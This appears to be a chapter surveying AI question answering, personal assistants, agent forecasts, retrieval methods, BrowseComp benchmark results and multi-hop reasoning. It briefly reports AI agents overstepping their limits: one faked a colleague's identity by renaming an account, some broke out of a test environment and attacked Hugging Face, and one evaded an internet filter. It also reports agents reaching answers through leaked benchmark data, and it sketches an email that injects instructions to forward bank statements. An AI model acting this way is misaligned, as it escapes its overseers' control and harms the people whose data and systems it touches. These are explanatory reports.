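Watson passed its original test and became a product that some hospitals used, but doctors never had good grounds to rely on its cancer advice without checking it. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics part of its health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative.

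### Medical question answering in 2026

By 2026 most new medical question-answering systems use language models, and the best evidence from clinics supports using them to check a clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an assistant that reviewed their notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The assistant used a model from OpenAI, which helped run the study. Results are much worse when members of the public use such models alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) gave 1,298 people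 in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The models by themselves named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using the models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. The models in both studies date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But people often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's replies, and a model that scores higher on medical exams won't necessarily fix either problem.

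## Personal assistants from the Knowledge Navigator to 2026

Unlike Watson, a personal assistant works from one person's messages, calendar and documents. These may come to only a few gigabytes, and the owner often remembers that the answer is somewhere in them. Apple made a film about such an assistant in 1987, promised one in June 2024 and began releasing it in September 2026.

### The professor and the butler

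Apple's film *Knowledge Navigator* lasts just over five minutes. A professor switches on a tablet the size of a large book, and a butler in a bow tie appears on the screen. The butler goes through the professor's messages and reminds him that he has to take someone to the airport by 2:00 and give a lecture on deforestation in the Amazon at 4:15.

The professor asks for recent research, and the butler finds and summarises an article by the professor's friend Jill Gilbert. The professor remembers that a "Dr. Flemson or something" attacked her work about five years earlier. The butler works out that he means John Fleming of Uppsala University and brings up Fleming's 2006 paper. The professor asks to see the rate of deforestation that Fleming forecast and then the actual rate, and the forecast was far off. When Gilbert calls by video, she and the professor combine their data in a simulation.

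The Knowledge Navigator's butler retrieves a paper from a name the professor only half remembers and cross-references its forecast with later measurements. The professor does most of the inference, roughly as Licklider had divided the work in 1960.

Apple made the film for a speech by its chief executive, John Sculley, at a conference on university computing in October 1987. Hugh Dubberly, one of its makers, recalled in an account from Dubberly Design Office (2007) that the team had six weeks and about $60,000. They made the butler talk because otherwise the professor would have just pointed at a screen in silence. They assumed that viewers would recognise the film as science fiction, since computers held conversations only in *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*.

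Bud Colligan, who paid for the film from his marketing budget, wrote in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator Video Came About* that the film had "nothing to do with our product strategy". University customers had been complaining that Apple had no vision, and he needed to show them one. The nearest thing to a forecast is in Sculley's book *Odyssey*, which says that Apple should have such a machine "early in the twenty-first century", which could mean any year from 2001 to perhaps 2030.

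### Siri and the matching date

On 4 October 2011 Apple announced Siri, a voice assistant for the iPhone 4S. The same day the writer Andy Baio worked out when the film takes place. The professor's calendar shows 16 September, and he describes a paper from 2006 as about five years old, so the year should be 2011 (Techdirt, *Did Apple Spill The Beans On Its New Voice Assistant Product*, 2011). Gizmodo (2011) wrote that Apple had been "off in their prediction by only 18 days" and that the butler was almost identical to Siri.

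The table compares them.

| What the butler does | Siri in October 2011 |
|---|---|
| Reads out the day's appointments | Yes |
| Summarises waiting messages | No, but it could read out new text messages |
| Handles video calls | Yes, through FaceTime |
| Finds a paper from a wrong name and a rough date | No, it could only search the web for the words it heard |
| Summarises an article | No |
| Compares a forecast with later data | No |
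| Helps to combine two people's data in a simulation | No |

Siri could do the butler's secretarial work but almost none of his work as a research assistant. Anyone could check the date in a minute, but comparing the abilities required time with a new phone that Apple had not yet begun to sell. Other parts of the film had also come true. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From 1987 to 2011 Apple's Prototype Prediction Is Eerily Prescient* (2011) argued that reality had exceeded the film in some ways because the iPad was better than the professor's tablet, which was a fair point about the hardware.

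The match is also weaker than it looks. Nobody in the film states the year, and "about five years ago" would fit 2010 or 2012 nearly as well. Apple made several more films like it, such as *Project 2000* and *Healthcare 2008*, so it had several chances for a film's date to fall close to the release of a relevant product. The writers also did not offer the script's date of 16 September as a prediction.

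### How the first assistants worked

Siri grew out of a research project that the US Defense Department funded, and Apple bought the company behind it in 2010. Amazon released Alexa in 2014. Both assistants handled a request in three stages. A speech recogniser turned the sound into text. A second program then matched the text to one of a fixed list of intents, the kinds of request that developers had prepared for, and picked out details such as a time or a name. Finally, code written for that intent carried out the action.

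For "Wake me at seven tomorrow", the second stage would produce something like this:

```
intent: SetAlarm
time:   07:00
date:   tomorrow
```

Companies that wanted to add a "skill" to Alexa wrote their own intents and gave Amazon sample sentences for each. The matching program could then handle wordings close to the samples. If nothing matched, the assistant apologised or ran a web search. Engadget's *If you don't like using Siri* describes people who asked for a song or an alarm and got a web search instead.

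Suppose that the professor in the film had owned an iPhone 4S and asked it three questions (the names of the intents are invented):

```
"What's on my calendar today?"          ReadCalendar(today)
"How do I get to the airport?"          GetDirections(airport)
"Will I be back from the airport
 in time for my lecture?"               no matching intent
```

The third question needs only the calendar and the map, and Siri had both. But the calendar intent ended by showing a list of appointments, and the map intent ended by opening a map. Neither passed its result to a program that could add the driving time to two o'clock and compare the sum with a quarter past four. A developer could have written a new intent for getting back in time for a lecture, but it could not have told someone whether a friend's flight would land before the restaurant closed.

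The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of intents. With 50 intents there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways of feeding the result of one into another, and 117,600 ways of chaining three. Most of these make no sense, but a person has to find the useful ones and write the code for each. Adding a fifty-first intent creates another 100 pairs to consider. By 2019 Alexa had more than 100,000 skills, which makes about ten billion pairs, mostly of skills from companies that had no contact with each other. Even if somebody had written the code for a pair, it would fail if one app listed a person as "Jill" and the other listed her as "J. Gilbert".

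Siri's founders started a second company, Viv Labs, to solve this problem. Developers specified what information each action needed and what it returned, and Viv chained together actions when one returned what another needed. In a 2016 demonstration, it answered whether it would be warmer than 70 degrees near the Golden Gate Bridge after five o'clock two days later. Developers no longer had to write every combination by hand, but people still had to formally describe every action and type of data, much as Cyc's staff did with common sense. Samsung bought Viv Labs in 2016.

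In 2015 Facebook gave a small group of users in California an assistant called M, which would accept any request. Software handled what it could, human contractors did the rest, and Facebook hoped the software would learn from their work. Alexandre Lebrun, who led the project, said that users began by asking about the weather and after a while wanted M to organise their wedding. The contractors could do such things, but employing enough of them to serve Facebook's more than a billion users would have been too expensive, and the software did not learn fast enough to replace them. Facebook closed M in January 2018.

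### Apple's promise of June 2024

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could answer the kind of question intents could not. An employee asked when her mother's flight would land. Siri was to take the flight details from an email her mother had sent and combine them with live flight tracking, a step for which Apple used the word "cross-references". The employee then asked about their lunch plans, which were in text messages, and how long the drive from the airport would take.

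Apple planned to release this as part of iOS 18, the iPhone software due that September, with some features following over the next year. According to MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026), the underlying architecture was not good enough. In March 2025 Apple admitted that the work would take longer than it had thought.

Apple then turned to Google, a competitor, for help. News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026) traces the deal from reports of early talks in August 2025 to a joint statement in January 2026, which announced a multi-year agreement for Apple to build its next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) describes Google's role more narrowly, saying that Apple used Gemini in training the models behind the new assistant.

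| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple demonstrates the new Siri and plans it for iOS 18 |
| March 2025 | Apple postpones it |
| January 2026 | Apple and Google announce their agreement |
| 8 June 2026 | Apple introduces "Siri AI" and lets developers test it |
| 14 September 2026 | iOS 27 comes out, with Siri AI as a beta in English |
| 26 October 2026 | Apple adds more languages |
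| November 2026 | Test versions of iOS 27.3 add actions inside Apple's apps |
| Spring 2027 (planned) | Apple begins accepting other companies' apps with custom Siri AI actions |

Apple therefore released Siri AI to the public almost exactly two years after iOS 18, and about fifteen months after its own one-year deadline.

### What Siri AI can do with a person's data

The new assistant is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. The phone first builds an index of its owner's messages, emails, photos, notes and files. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* calls this a semantic index, which finds items by their meaning as well as their words. When the owner asks a question, a component that Apple (2026) calls the system orchestrator can draw on this index and on a set of app actions. A language model works out the answer on the phone or on Apple's servers.

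This avoids the need to write every pair of intents by hand. A language model can use the result of one action to choose the next, so nobody has to anticipate the question about the airport and the lecture. As with Lucy's agent and her mother's insurer in the Semantic Web story, the makers of each app still have to give Siri AI access, and some may prefer customers to open their own app.

Most of Apple's examples are less ambitious than the mother's flight. In its June 2026 announcement, Apple suggests asking for a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, a hotel confirmation number in an old email or photos from a recent trip. These are retrieval tasks, because one item or a group of similar items holds the answer. News Anyway gives a slightly harder example, finding the last day to cancel a hotel booking for a refund. If the email gives the deadline as "48 hours before arrival",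 the assistant has to find the arrival date and count back from it. MacRumors lists a request for directions to "that place I was supposed to meet Eric tomorrow", for which the assistant has to combine an appointment or a message with a map.

Independent evidence mostly comes from reviewers trying a few questions on their own phones, because nobody can publish a benchmark made of other people's private mail. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) judged the assistant better than the old Siri but still clearly in a testing phase, with inconsistent bugs in how and when it worked.

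The test in TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* closely resembles the scene with "Dr. Flemson". The reviewer asked for the email with his tickets to *Hubris* in October and the date of the show. Siri AI searched his mail but didn't find the tickets until he added that they were "at the Griffin". It needed this hint even though it had the right title and month, whereas the butler in the film recovered from a wrong name.

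The reviewer could give one because he knew he had bought tickets. Someone who had forgotten and asked only whether she had plans that evening might have accepted the answer that she was free. An assistant that sometimes misses an email can help its owner find things she remembers, but she can't rely on it when it finds nothing.

By December, Apple had delivered the features it promised in 2024 for finding and using personal information, but only some of those for taking action. MacRumors had written during the summer's testing that the promised features had been delivered. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta 2 With Smarter Siri AI* reports that many of the promised actions inside apps, such as creating a calendar event with its guests and location, missed the September release. Apple put them into iOS 27.3, which people expected in December, but it was still in its third beta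 around the start of that month, according to Tom's Guide's *iOS 27.3 upgrades Siri AI in ways you may not like*. Actions from other companies' apps were further behind. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, reports that developers could test them internally from November but could not submit them to the App Store until spring.

Many iPhone owners couldn't use Siri AI. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and in September users had to join a waiting list. Apple excluded iPhones in the European Union and all its devices in China from the launch. Multiplayer.it's *Disponibile la beta 3 di iOS 27.3* attributes the exclusion of iPhones in the EU, which was still in place at the start of December, to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how large technology companies run their platforms. Running the models is also expensive. Axios (2026) reported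 in June that Apple would limit daily requests because of the load on its servers, and users who want more have to pay for extra storage.

The assistant Apple promised is now in ordinary use, though it is still a beta. Nobody has shown that people can rely on it without checking its output.

### The "year of agents"

By early 2025 the larger promises were about agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps by operating other software. Many executives called 2025 the year of agents, which is too vague to grade, but four forecasts were more specific. The consulting firm Deloitte published one in November 2024. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made another in his blog post *Reflections*, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a third on Joe Rogan's podcast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, contains the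 fourth.

| Forecaster | What was to happen in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | A quarter of companies using generative AI start agent pilots or trials | Happened, but a trial is easy to start |
| Altman | Agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | Agents started work, mostly in programming, but their effect on output was hard to see |
| Zuckerberg | An AI can "probably" do the work of a mid-level engineer | It wrote a lot of code, but engineers had to direct and check it |
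| *AI 2027* | Companies sell agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Largely right |

Altman said "may" and Zuckerberg said "probably", and neither gave a number, so their forecasts are somewhat harder to call wrong. The most accurate of the four forecasts came from people who expected AI to progress extremely fast after 2025. They had thought about what a nearly good enough assistant would be like, and guessed that customers would try it and give up.

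*TheAgentCompany*, by Xu, Song and colleagues, tested agents on office work in an imitation software company with its own files and chat system. It set them 175 tasks in areas such as administration, finance and programming. The best agent in the 2025 results completed 30% of the tasks by itself. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to consult, so it changed the name on another employee's account to that colleague's. Models have improved much since then, so the 30% figure is useful for grading forecasts about 2025 but is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

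McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Smaller firms are well behind. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported the same month that the share of all US firms using AI of any kind had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. By then, more than half a year after Altman's deadline for agents to join the workforce, many large companies were using them, but most had yet to see an effect on profit.

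Andrej Karpathy had objected to the slogan in October 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry should be talking about the decade of agents instead. He compared agents to an employee or an intern, and said people didn't give them that kind of work because the agents couldn't do it. He thought that agents were still poor at using a computer and could not remember what someone had told them, and that fixing such faults would take about ten years.

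Karpathy's forecast has a start date and a clearer standard than most, but no probability. Developers have begun to work on the faults he listed. According to The Free Press Journal's *iOS 27.2 Released*, for example, Apple's notes for the update describe a Siri AI that retains useful context from earlier conversations. A stored note can remind an assistant how a boss likes reports written, but an intern given the same instruction will also get better at writing them. In July 2026, Zuckerberg moved some way towards Karpathy's view when he said that agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected.

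### The pauses of 2026

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks during the summer, and Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

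Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions delayed the newest models by weeks or months, and people could keep using the assistants they already had. Apple lost more time to ordinary engineering trouble. But the fault that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra matters a lot for a personal assistant, which has access to its owner's mail and can send messages in her name. If she asks it to find out when her mother's flight lands, it shouldn't also rebook the flight. The text of her emails goes into the same context window as her question, so the assistant has to stay within her request even when an email contains somebody else's instructions. A stranger could send her an email telling the assistant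 to forward her bank statements, and she might never open that email herself.

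## Finding evidence: from keyword search to browsing agents

The reviewer who asked Siri AI for his theatre tickets had to say where the show was before the assistant found the email, even though it was searching only one person's mail. Finding the right item is harder in a knowledge store with millions of documents. To do it, a program can match words, compare embeddings, or search repeatedly, changing its queries as it reads.

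### Matching words and comparing embeddings

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The standard method, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 papers for "scarrin kidney", and 200 of them contain "kidney" but only 2 contain "scarrin". In a simplified version of BM25, a word's weight is the logarithm of the total number of papers divided by the number that contain the word:

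```
kidney:   ln(1000 / 200) = 1.6
scarrin:  ln(1000 / 2)   = 6.2
```

A paper with both words scores 7.8, and one with only "kidney" scores 1.6. The full formula also raises the score when a word repeats, by a smaller amount each time, and corrects for document length. But it still can't connect "scarrin" with Q7.

An embedding search compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. Real lists are much longer, but two numbers are enough to show the method. Suppose the question "Which diseases raise Q7?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a passage about scarrin has (0.6, 0.8), and a passage about hospital parking has (−0.6, 0.8). The scarrin passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the parking passage scores 0, so the search returns the scarrin passage. This only works if the embedding model has learned to place the question and the passage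 close together, which is less likely for a protein name coined last year.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model can answer from the results of either kind of search. The system usually splits its documents into passages in advance and gives the model only the best few.

The builder has to decide how much text to fetch, and fetching too little can leave out the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 830 hard questions, using a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages. Each search returned five pages, cut to their first 512 tokens to save money. For 13.5% of the questions, that cut removed the answer from every page that contained it. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole pages, its accuracy rose from 35% to 44%.

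### The limit on embeddings

Embeddings have a mathematical limit that better training can't remove. Suppose a knowledge store has four documents, each listing what one person likes, and each embedding has only two numbers. Search systems usually scale all embeddings to the same length, so each document is a point on a circle. The documents for Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev sit in that order around the circle. A question is also a point on the circle, and the search returns the two nearest documents.

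This search can return Ann and Ben, Ben and Carla, Carla and Dev, or Dev and Ann. It can never return Ann and Carla, because wherever the question falls, either Ben or Dev will be among the nearest two. If Ann and Carla are the only people who like chess, the search will get "Who likes chess?" wrong. Rearranging the people only changes which two of the six pairs the search can't return. Adding a third number solves the problem, because four points can then form a pyramid in which each point is next to the other three.

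Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Take *n* documents whose embeddings have *d* numbers each, and require that for every possible set of *k* documents there is some question that returns exactly that set. Also require a safety margin, so that the worst-scoring document in the set beats the best-scoring document outside it by at least 2γ. Then

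C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of *k* documents. The proof is about room. Two questions that need different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the questions won't overlap. These balls all lie inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. If *d* stays fixed while the store grows, the number of sets eventually exceeds the room available.

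The table gives the smallest *d* that the formula allows for a margin of γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical.

| Documents in the store | Sets of 2 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 809 | 7,137 |

Embeddings for searching the web usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest that researchers use have about 4,096. The theorem therefore rules out very little for questions with two right documents, but a lot for questions with a thousand. It gives only the minimum size, though. When Weller and colleagues let a computer choose the numbers freely to fit the test's answers, embeddings of 100 documents needed more than 18 numbers each to make every pair retrievable, while the theorem's minimum is only 4.

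People and agents increasingly ask questions with several conditions joined by "and" and "or". Such questions can single out almost any combination of documents, so even those of these sets that seem unlikely to be requested may be needed.

The team also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has exactly two right documents, drawn from a group of 46 that can form 1,035 different pairs. Leading embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. In an easier version with only the 46 documents, no embedding model found all the right ones, even with 20 results per question.

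The theorem explains only part of this failure. Twelve well-chosen numbers per embedding are enough for the 46 documents, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Training one model on similar questions barely helped. Embedding models seem to make poor use of the numbers they have, which is a different problem from having too few, and future models may fix it.

Some other methods avoid the limit. BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT because it in effect represents each document as a list with an entry for every word in the vocabulary. Models that use a separate embedding for each token did much better than those with one per document, but were still far from perfect. A language model that reads the question and the documents together has no such limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 documents.

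Keyword search did well partly because the questions and documents used the same words. When the researchers replaced words in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by almost 90%, and that of one leading embedding model fell by 39%. Having a language model read everything in a large store is too slow, so many systems use keywords or embeddings to make a shortlist and a stronger model to reorder it.

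### Agents that change their queries

An agent can use any of these methods as a tool. For the orvatine question from the first section, its searches might go like this:

```
"drugs that block protein Q7"    -> orvatine approval documents
"protein Q7 other names"         -> database entry that lists "scarrin"
"scarrin raised in disease"      -> 2024 kidney paper
```

The agent got the word "scarrin" from its second search and used it in the third query. A system that searched only once would have had to find the kidney paper from the wording of the original question, which doesn't include "scarrin".

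Chen and colleagues compared searching once per question with letting a model search repeatedly. When they used each question as a single query, the best embedding model found 48% of the documents needed as evidence in its top 100 results. GPT-5 used the same embedding model but wrote an average of 22 queries per question. It got five results per query, so it saw at most about 110 documents per question on average, and it found 79% of the evidence documents.

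They also gave the same agents different search tools.

| Agent | Accuracy with keyword search | Accuracy with embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 36% |
| o3 | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 70% |

Embeddings won easily here, but keyword search had beaten them on LIMIT, so neither method is better in general. The results probably differ because the people who wrote these questions described things indirectly, while LIMIT's questions repeat the documents' words.

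Finding the evidence was also much harder than using it. When the researchers simply handed GPT-4.1 the right documents, its accuracy rose to 93%. (Combining facts can be harder than this, as the next section explains.)

### BrowseComp from 2025 to 2026

The 830 questions come from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025 to test agents on facts that are hard to find on the web. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on a later benchmark, the question writers started with a fact, such as the name of a school, and added conditions until only that answer fitted. One question describes a place of learning partly by a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. The writers checked that leading models failed each question and that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes,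 they made the question harder.

People do badly on these questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that people solved 30% of them when they could use only web search and had to work for at least two hours before giving up on one.

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) records a score of 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research agent, the best-known result from the benchmark's launch. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 91.5% for its new flagship model in the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. The table also includes some of the models in between, with two results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

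| System | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | February 2026 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | February 2026 | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

In a year and a half, agents went from answering about half the questions correctly to answering nine in ten. The developers used different tools and budgets, so small differences in the table mean little. Astra is only about one point ahead of OpenAI's previous model, which scored 90.4%, and scores may not be able to rise much further. When Chen and colleagues had students look for web pages that supported the official answers, the students could confirm the answers to only 830 of the 1,005 questions they examined. They may have missed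 some pages, but some answers may also depend on pages that have since changed or disappeared.

### What more searching buys

An agent's score depends heavily on how long it is allowed to search. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of effort.

| Effort | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.2 | 25% |
| Medium | 9.6 | 38% |
| High | 18.4 | 43% |

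The first seven or so extra searches came with a gain of 13 points, and the next nine with a gain of 5. These gains aren't due to searching alone, because a higher setting also makes the model reason for longer.

Long searches fill the context window with old results. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 summarise its earlier work whenever the window reached 50,000 tokens, which let it use up to 10 million tokens on one question. Most questions needed far fewer, but on very hard ones a limit of 10 million worked much better than 1 million. In the version with several agents, a coordinating agent gave parts of the question to other agents, each with its own context window, and did no searching itself.

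How an agent clears its context window can matter as much as which model it uses. Xie and colleagues trained an agent that labels the claims in its summaries as trusted, untrusted or uncertain. It scored 45.5% on BrowseComp in one setup and 64.6% in another, "discard-all", which deletes the old search history when the window fills. The model was the same in both setups, and the 19-point gain is larger than the gap between Deep Research and Claude Opus 4.5 in the table above.

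OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, so answering a question that used 10 million tokens would cost about $100 before any discount for text the model has already processed. A company might pay that to settle an important legal question but not to find a colleague's slides.

### Leaked answers and remembered answers

BrowseComp's answers are supposed to be secret, but some have leaked onto the web, where a searching agent can find them. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered its scores for Opus 4.6 after an improved check for cheating. In the test with one agent, the check found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the test with several agents, the check found 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got 8 right, so the score fell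 only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The leaks that Anthropic found therefore barely affected the result. But such checks can catch only the leaks they are designed to recognise, and research papers keep adding more. *LiveBrowseComp*, for example, prints two of its own questions with their answers.

Memory seems to inflate the scores much more than leaks do. *LiveBrowseComp* took away the agents' search tools and gave them four attempts at each BrowseComp question. MiniMax M2.5 still got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. When the agents did have search tools, more than half of their queries contained their own guesses instead of something they had read. An agent that already suspects the answer only needs to confirm it, which is much easier than finding it.

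In another experiment, the researchers left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 then got 8% right, far worse than without search. The researchers concluded that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because an agent should become less confident in a guess if it can't find support for it. But it shouldn't then choose a different answer with no better support, and the remaining documents included many that looked relevant but weren't.

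The same team wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

GPT-5.4, which had the best score on the new questions, fell from 72% to 43%. It still beat the people, so agents can search. The models dated from the first half of 2026, and clearing their context windows would probably have raised their scores, but the researchers didn't allow it. The result is weak evidence of how Astra would do, but it is a good reason not to read Astra's 91.5% as the chance that it will find an unfamiliar fact.

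### Why short answers flatter an agent

BrowseComp's answers are names, dates and other short facts, so a program can mark an agent's answer simply by comparing it with the official one. Users can also check the answers easily. Someone who has spent two hours looking for a school can confirm in a few minutes that the school an agent suggests held the right events in 2002 and 2003.

It takes longer to confirm that no other school fits. Few users will check as thoroughly as *LiveBrowseComp*, which had several language models suggest rival answers to its own questions and then had people test each one against all the conditions.

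Many practical questions don't have a single short answer at all. A lawyer may want every contract with a certain clause, and to check the agent's list she would have to look for contracts that aren't on it. BrowseComp also has no questions whose right answer is "none found", because its writers always started from a fact that existed. (Full research reports, which contain many claims, raise further problems that a later section covers.)

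Users could check an agent's answers less if its stated confidence were accurate. Chen and colleagues asked for a confidence figure with each answer and measured the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. With embedding search, the gap was 9 points for GPT-5 and 55 points for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's figures were informative, but a 9-point gap is still large for anyone who plans to act on an answer without checking it.

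Retrieval by agents has clearly succeeded as test performance, but these results don't support relying on an agent to have found everything.

### Finding things inside the context window

If a knowledge store fits in the context window, the model can read all of it without searching, but it still has to find the right passage in what it has read. OpenAI tests this with a benchmark called MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The model gets a very long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem about the same subject, and has to reproduce, say, the fourth poem. The score measures how closely its text matches the original.

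Early in 2026 this was still difficult. Anthropic reported that, on conversations of roughly half a million to a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 78.3%. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of that length, up from 73.8% for OpenAI's previous model, and 100% on conversations half as long.

This big improvement weakens the old warning that models lose track of information as their context window fills. But MRCR's requests specify exactly which item to find, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model given a million tokens would connect a question about Q7 to a passage about scarrin that answers it.

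Most knowledge stores also don't fit in the window. The web pages in Chen and colleagues' collection contain more than 500 million words, enough to fill a million-token window several hundred times.

### Company documents

A company's files are usually spread over shared drives, email, chat and customer databases, and different employees are allowed to read different parts. Suppose a junior employee asks a search system what discount the company gives a customer called Harlow. The contract, on a shared drive, sets the discount at 10%, but the sales director later raised it to 15% in an email that only managers can open. The system should answer 15% if a manager asks, but it can only give the junior employee the outdated figure of 10%.

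The system also has to apply permissions at the right moment. If it searches first and removes forbidden documents afterwards, it may throw out all five top results and report that nothing exists, even though the sixth was useful and permitted. Removing forbidden documents before the search avoids this, but the system needs an up-to-date copy of the permissions from every drive and mailbox. If that copy is out of date, the model may quote a confidential file to somebody who has just lost access to it.

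BrowseComp can't test any of this, because its documents are public and every agent may read all of them. Newer tests have mostly made the store bigger. *CORE* (2026), for example, tests agents on about six million Wikipedia articles and on versions of BrowseComp questions set in a web collection of 400 billion tokens. Size does make evidence harder to find. When Chen and colleagues added almost 9.7 million pages to their collection, the share of the evidence in their best embedding model's top 100 results fell from 48% to 38%. But a larger public collection still can't test how agents handle permissions or private nicknames for customers.

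The recent facts in *LiveBrowseComp* are closer to a company's private files in one respect, because a language model is unlikely to have seen either in training and so can't guess the answer from memory. Scores of 28% to 43% on the benchmark probably understate how well models would do on ordinary office questions, because its writers excluded any question that a person could solve within half an hour.

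Some companies will also refuse to send their files to an outside model. Xie and colleagues suggest small models that a hospital or law firm could run on its own computers. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were surprisingly good at finding facts but much worse at writing reports.

An agent might avoid some of the trouble with permissions by searching the files directly. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tests agents that search a collection with ordinary command-line tools and no index. If such an agent ran under the junior employee's account, it could open only what she can open, and nobody would have to keep a second copy of the permissions. It would still need access to the email, the chat and the customer database, and it would still tell her that Harlow's discount is 10%.

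## Joining facts: multi-step inference in language models

A manager's search may return both Harlow's contract and the later email, but the model still has to join them to get the answer, 15%. With both documents in its context window, it can write out the steps one at a time. Models do much less well when they try to join facts internally and write only the answer. This matters because a model may have learned both facts needed for the orvatine answer in training without ever connecting them.

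### One question worked both ways

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" This is a two-hop question, the simplest kind of multi-hop question. The first hop goes from the song to John Lennon and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

If the model can write out its reasoning, it first writes that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon. His name is then in the context window, so the remaining question is no harder than "Who was John Lennon's spouse?"

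If the model has to answer at once, "Yoko" must be the first word it writes. To choose each token, a model passes the text through a stack of layers in a fixed order (one of the models in the study has 32). An early layer has to identify Lennon, and a later one has to look up his wife. If the model stores the fact about the marriage in an earlier layer than the fact about the song, it identifies Lennon too late to look up his wife.

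### The reversal curse

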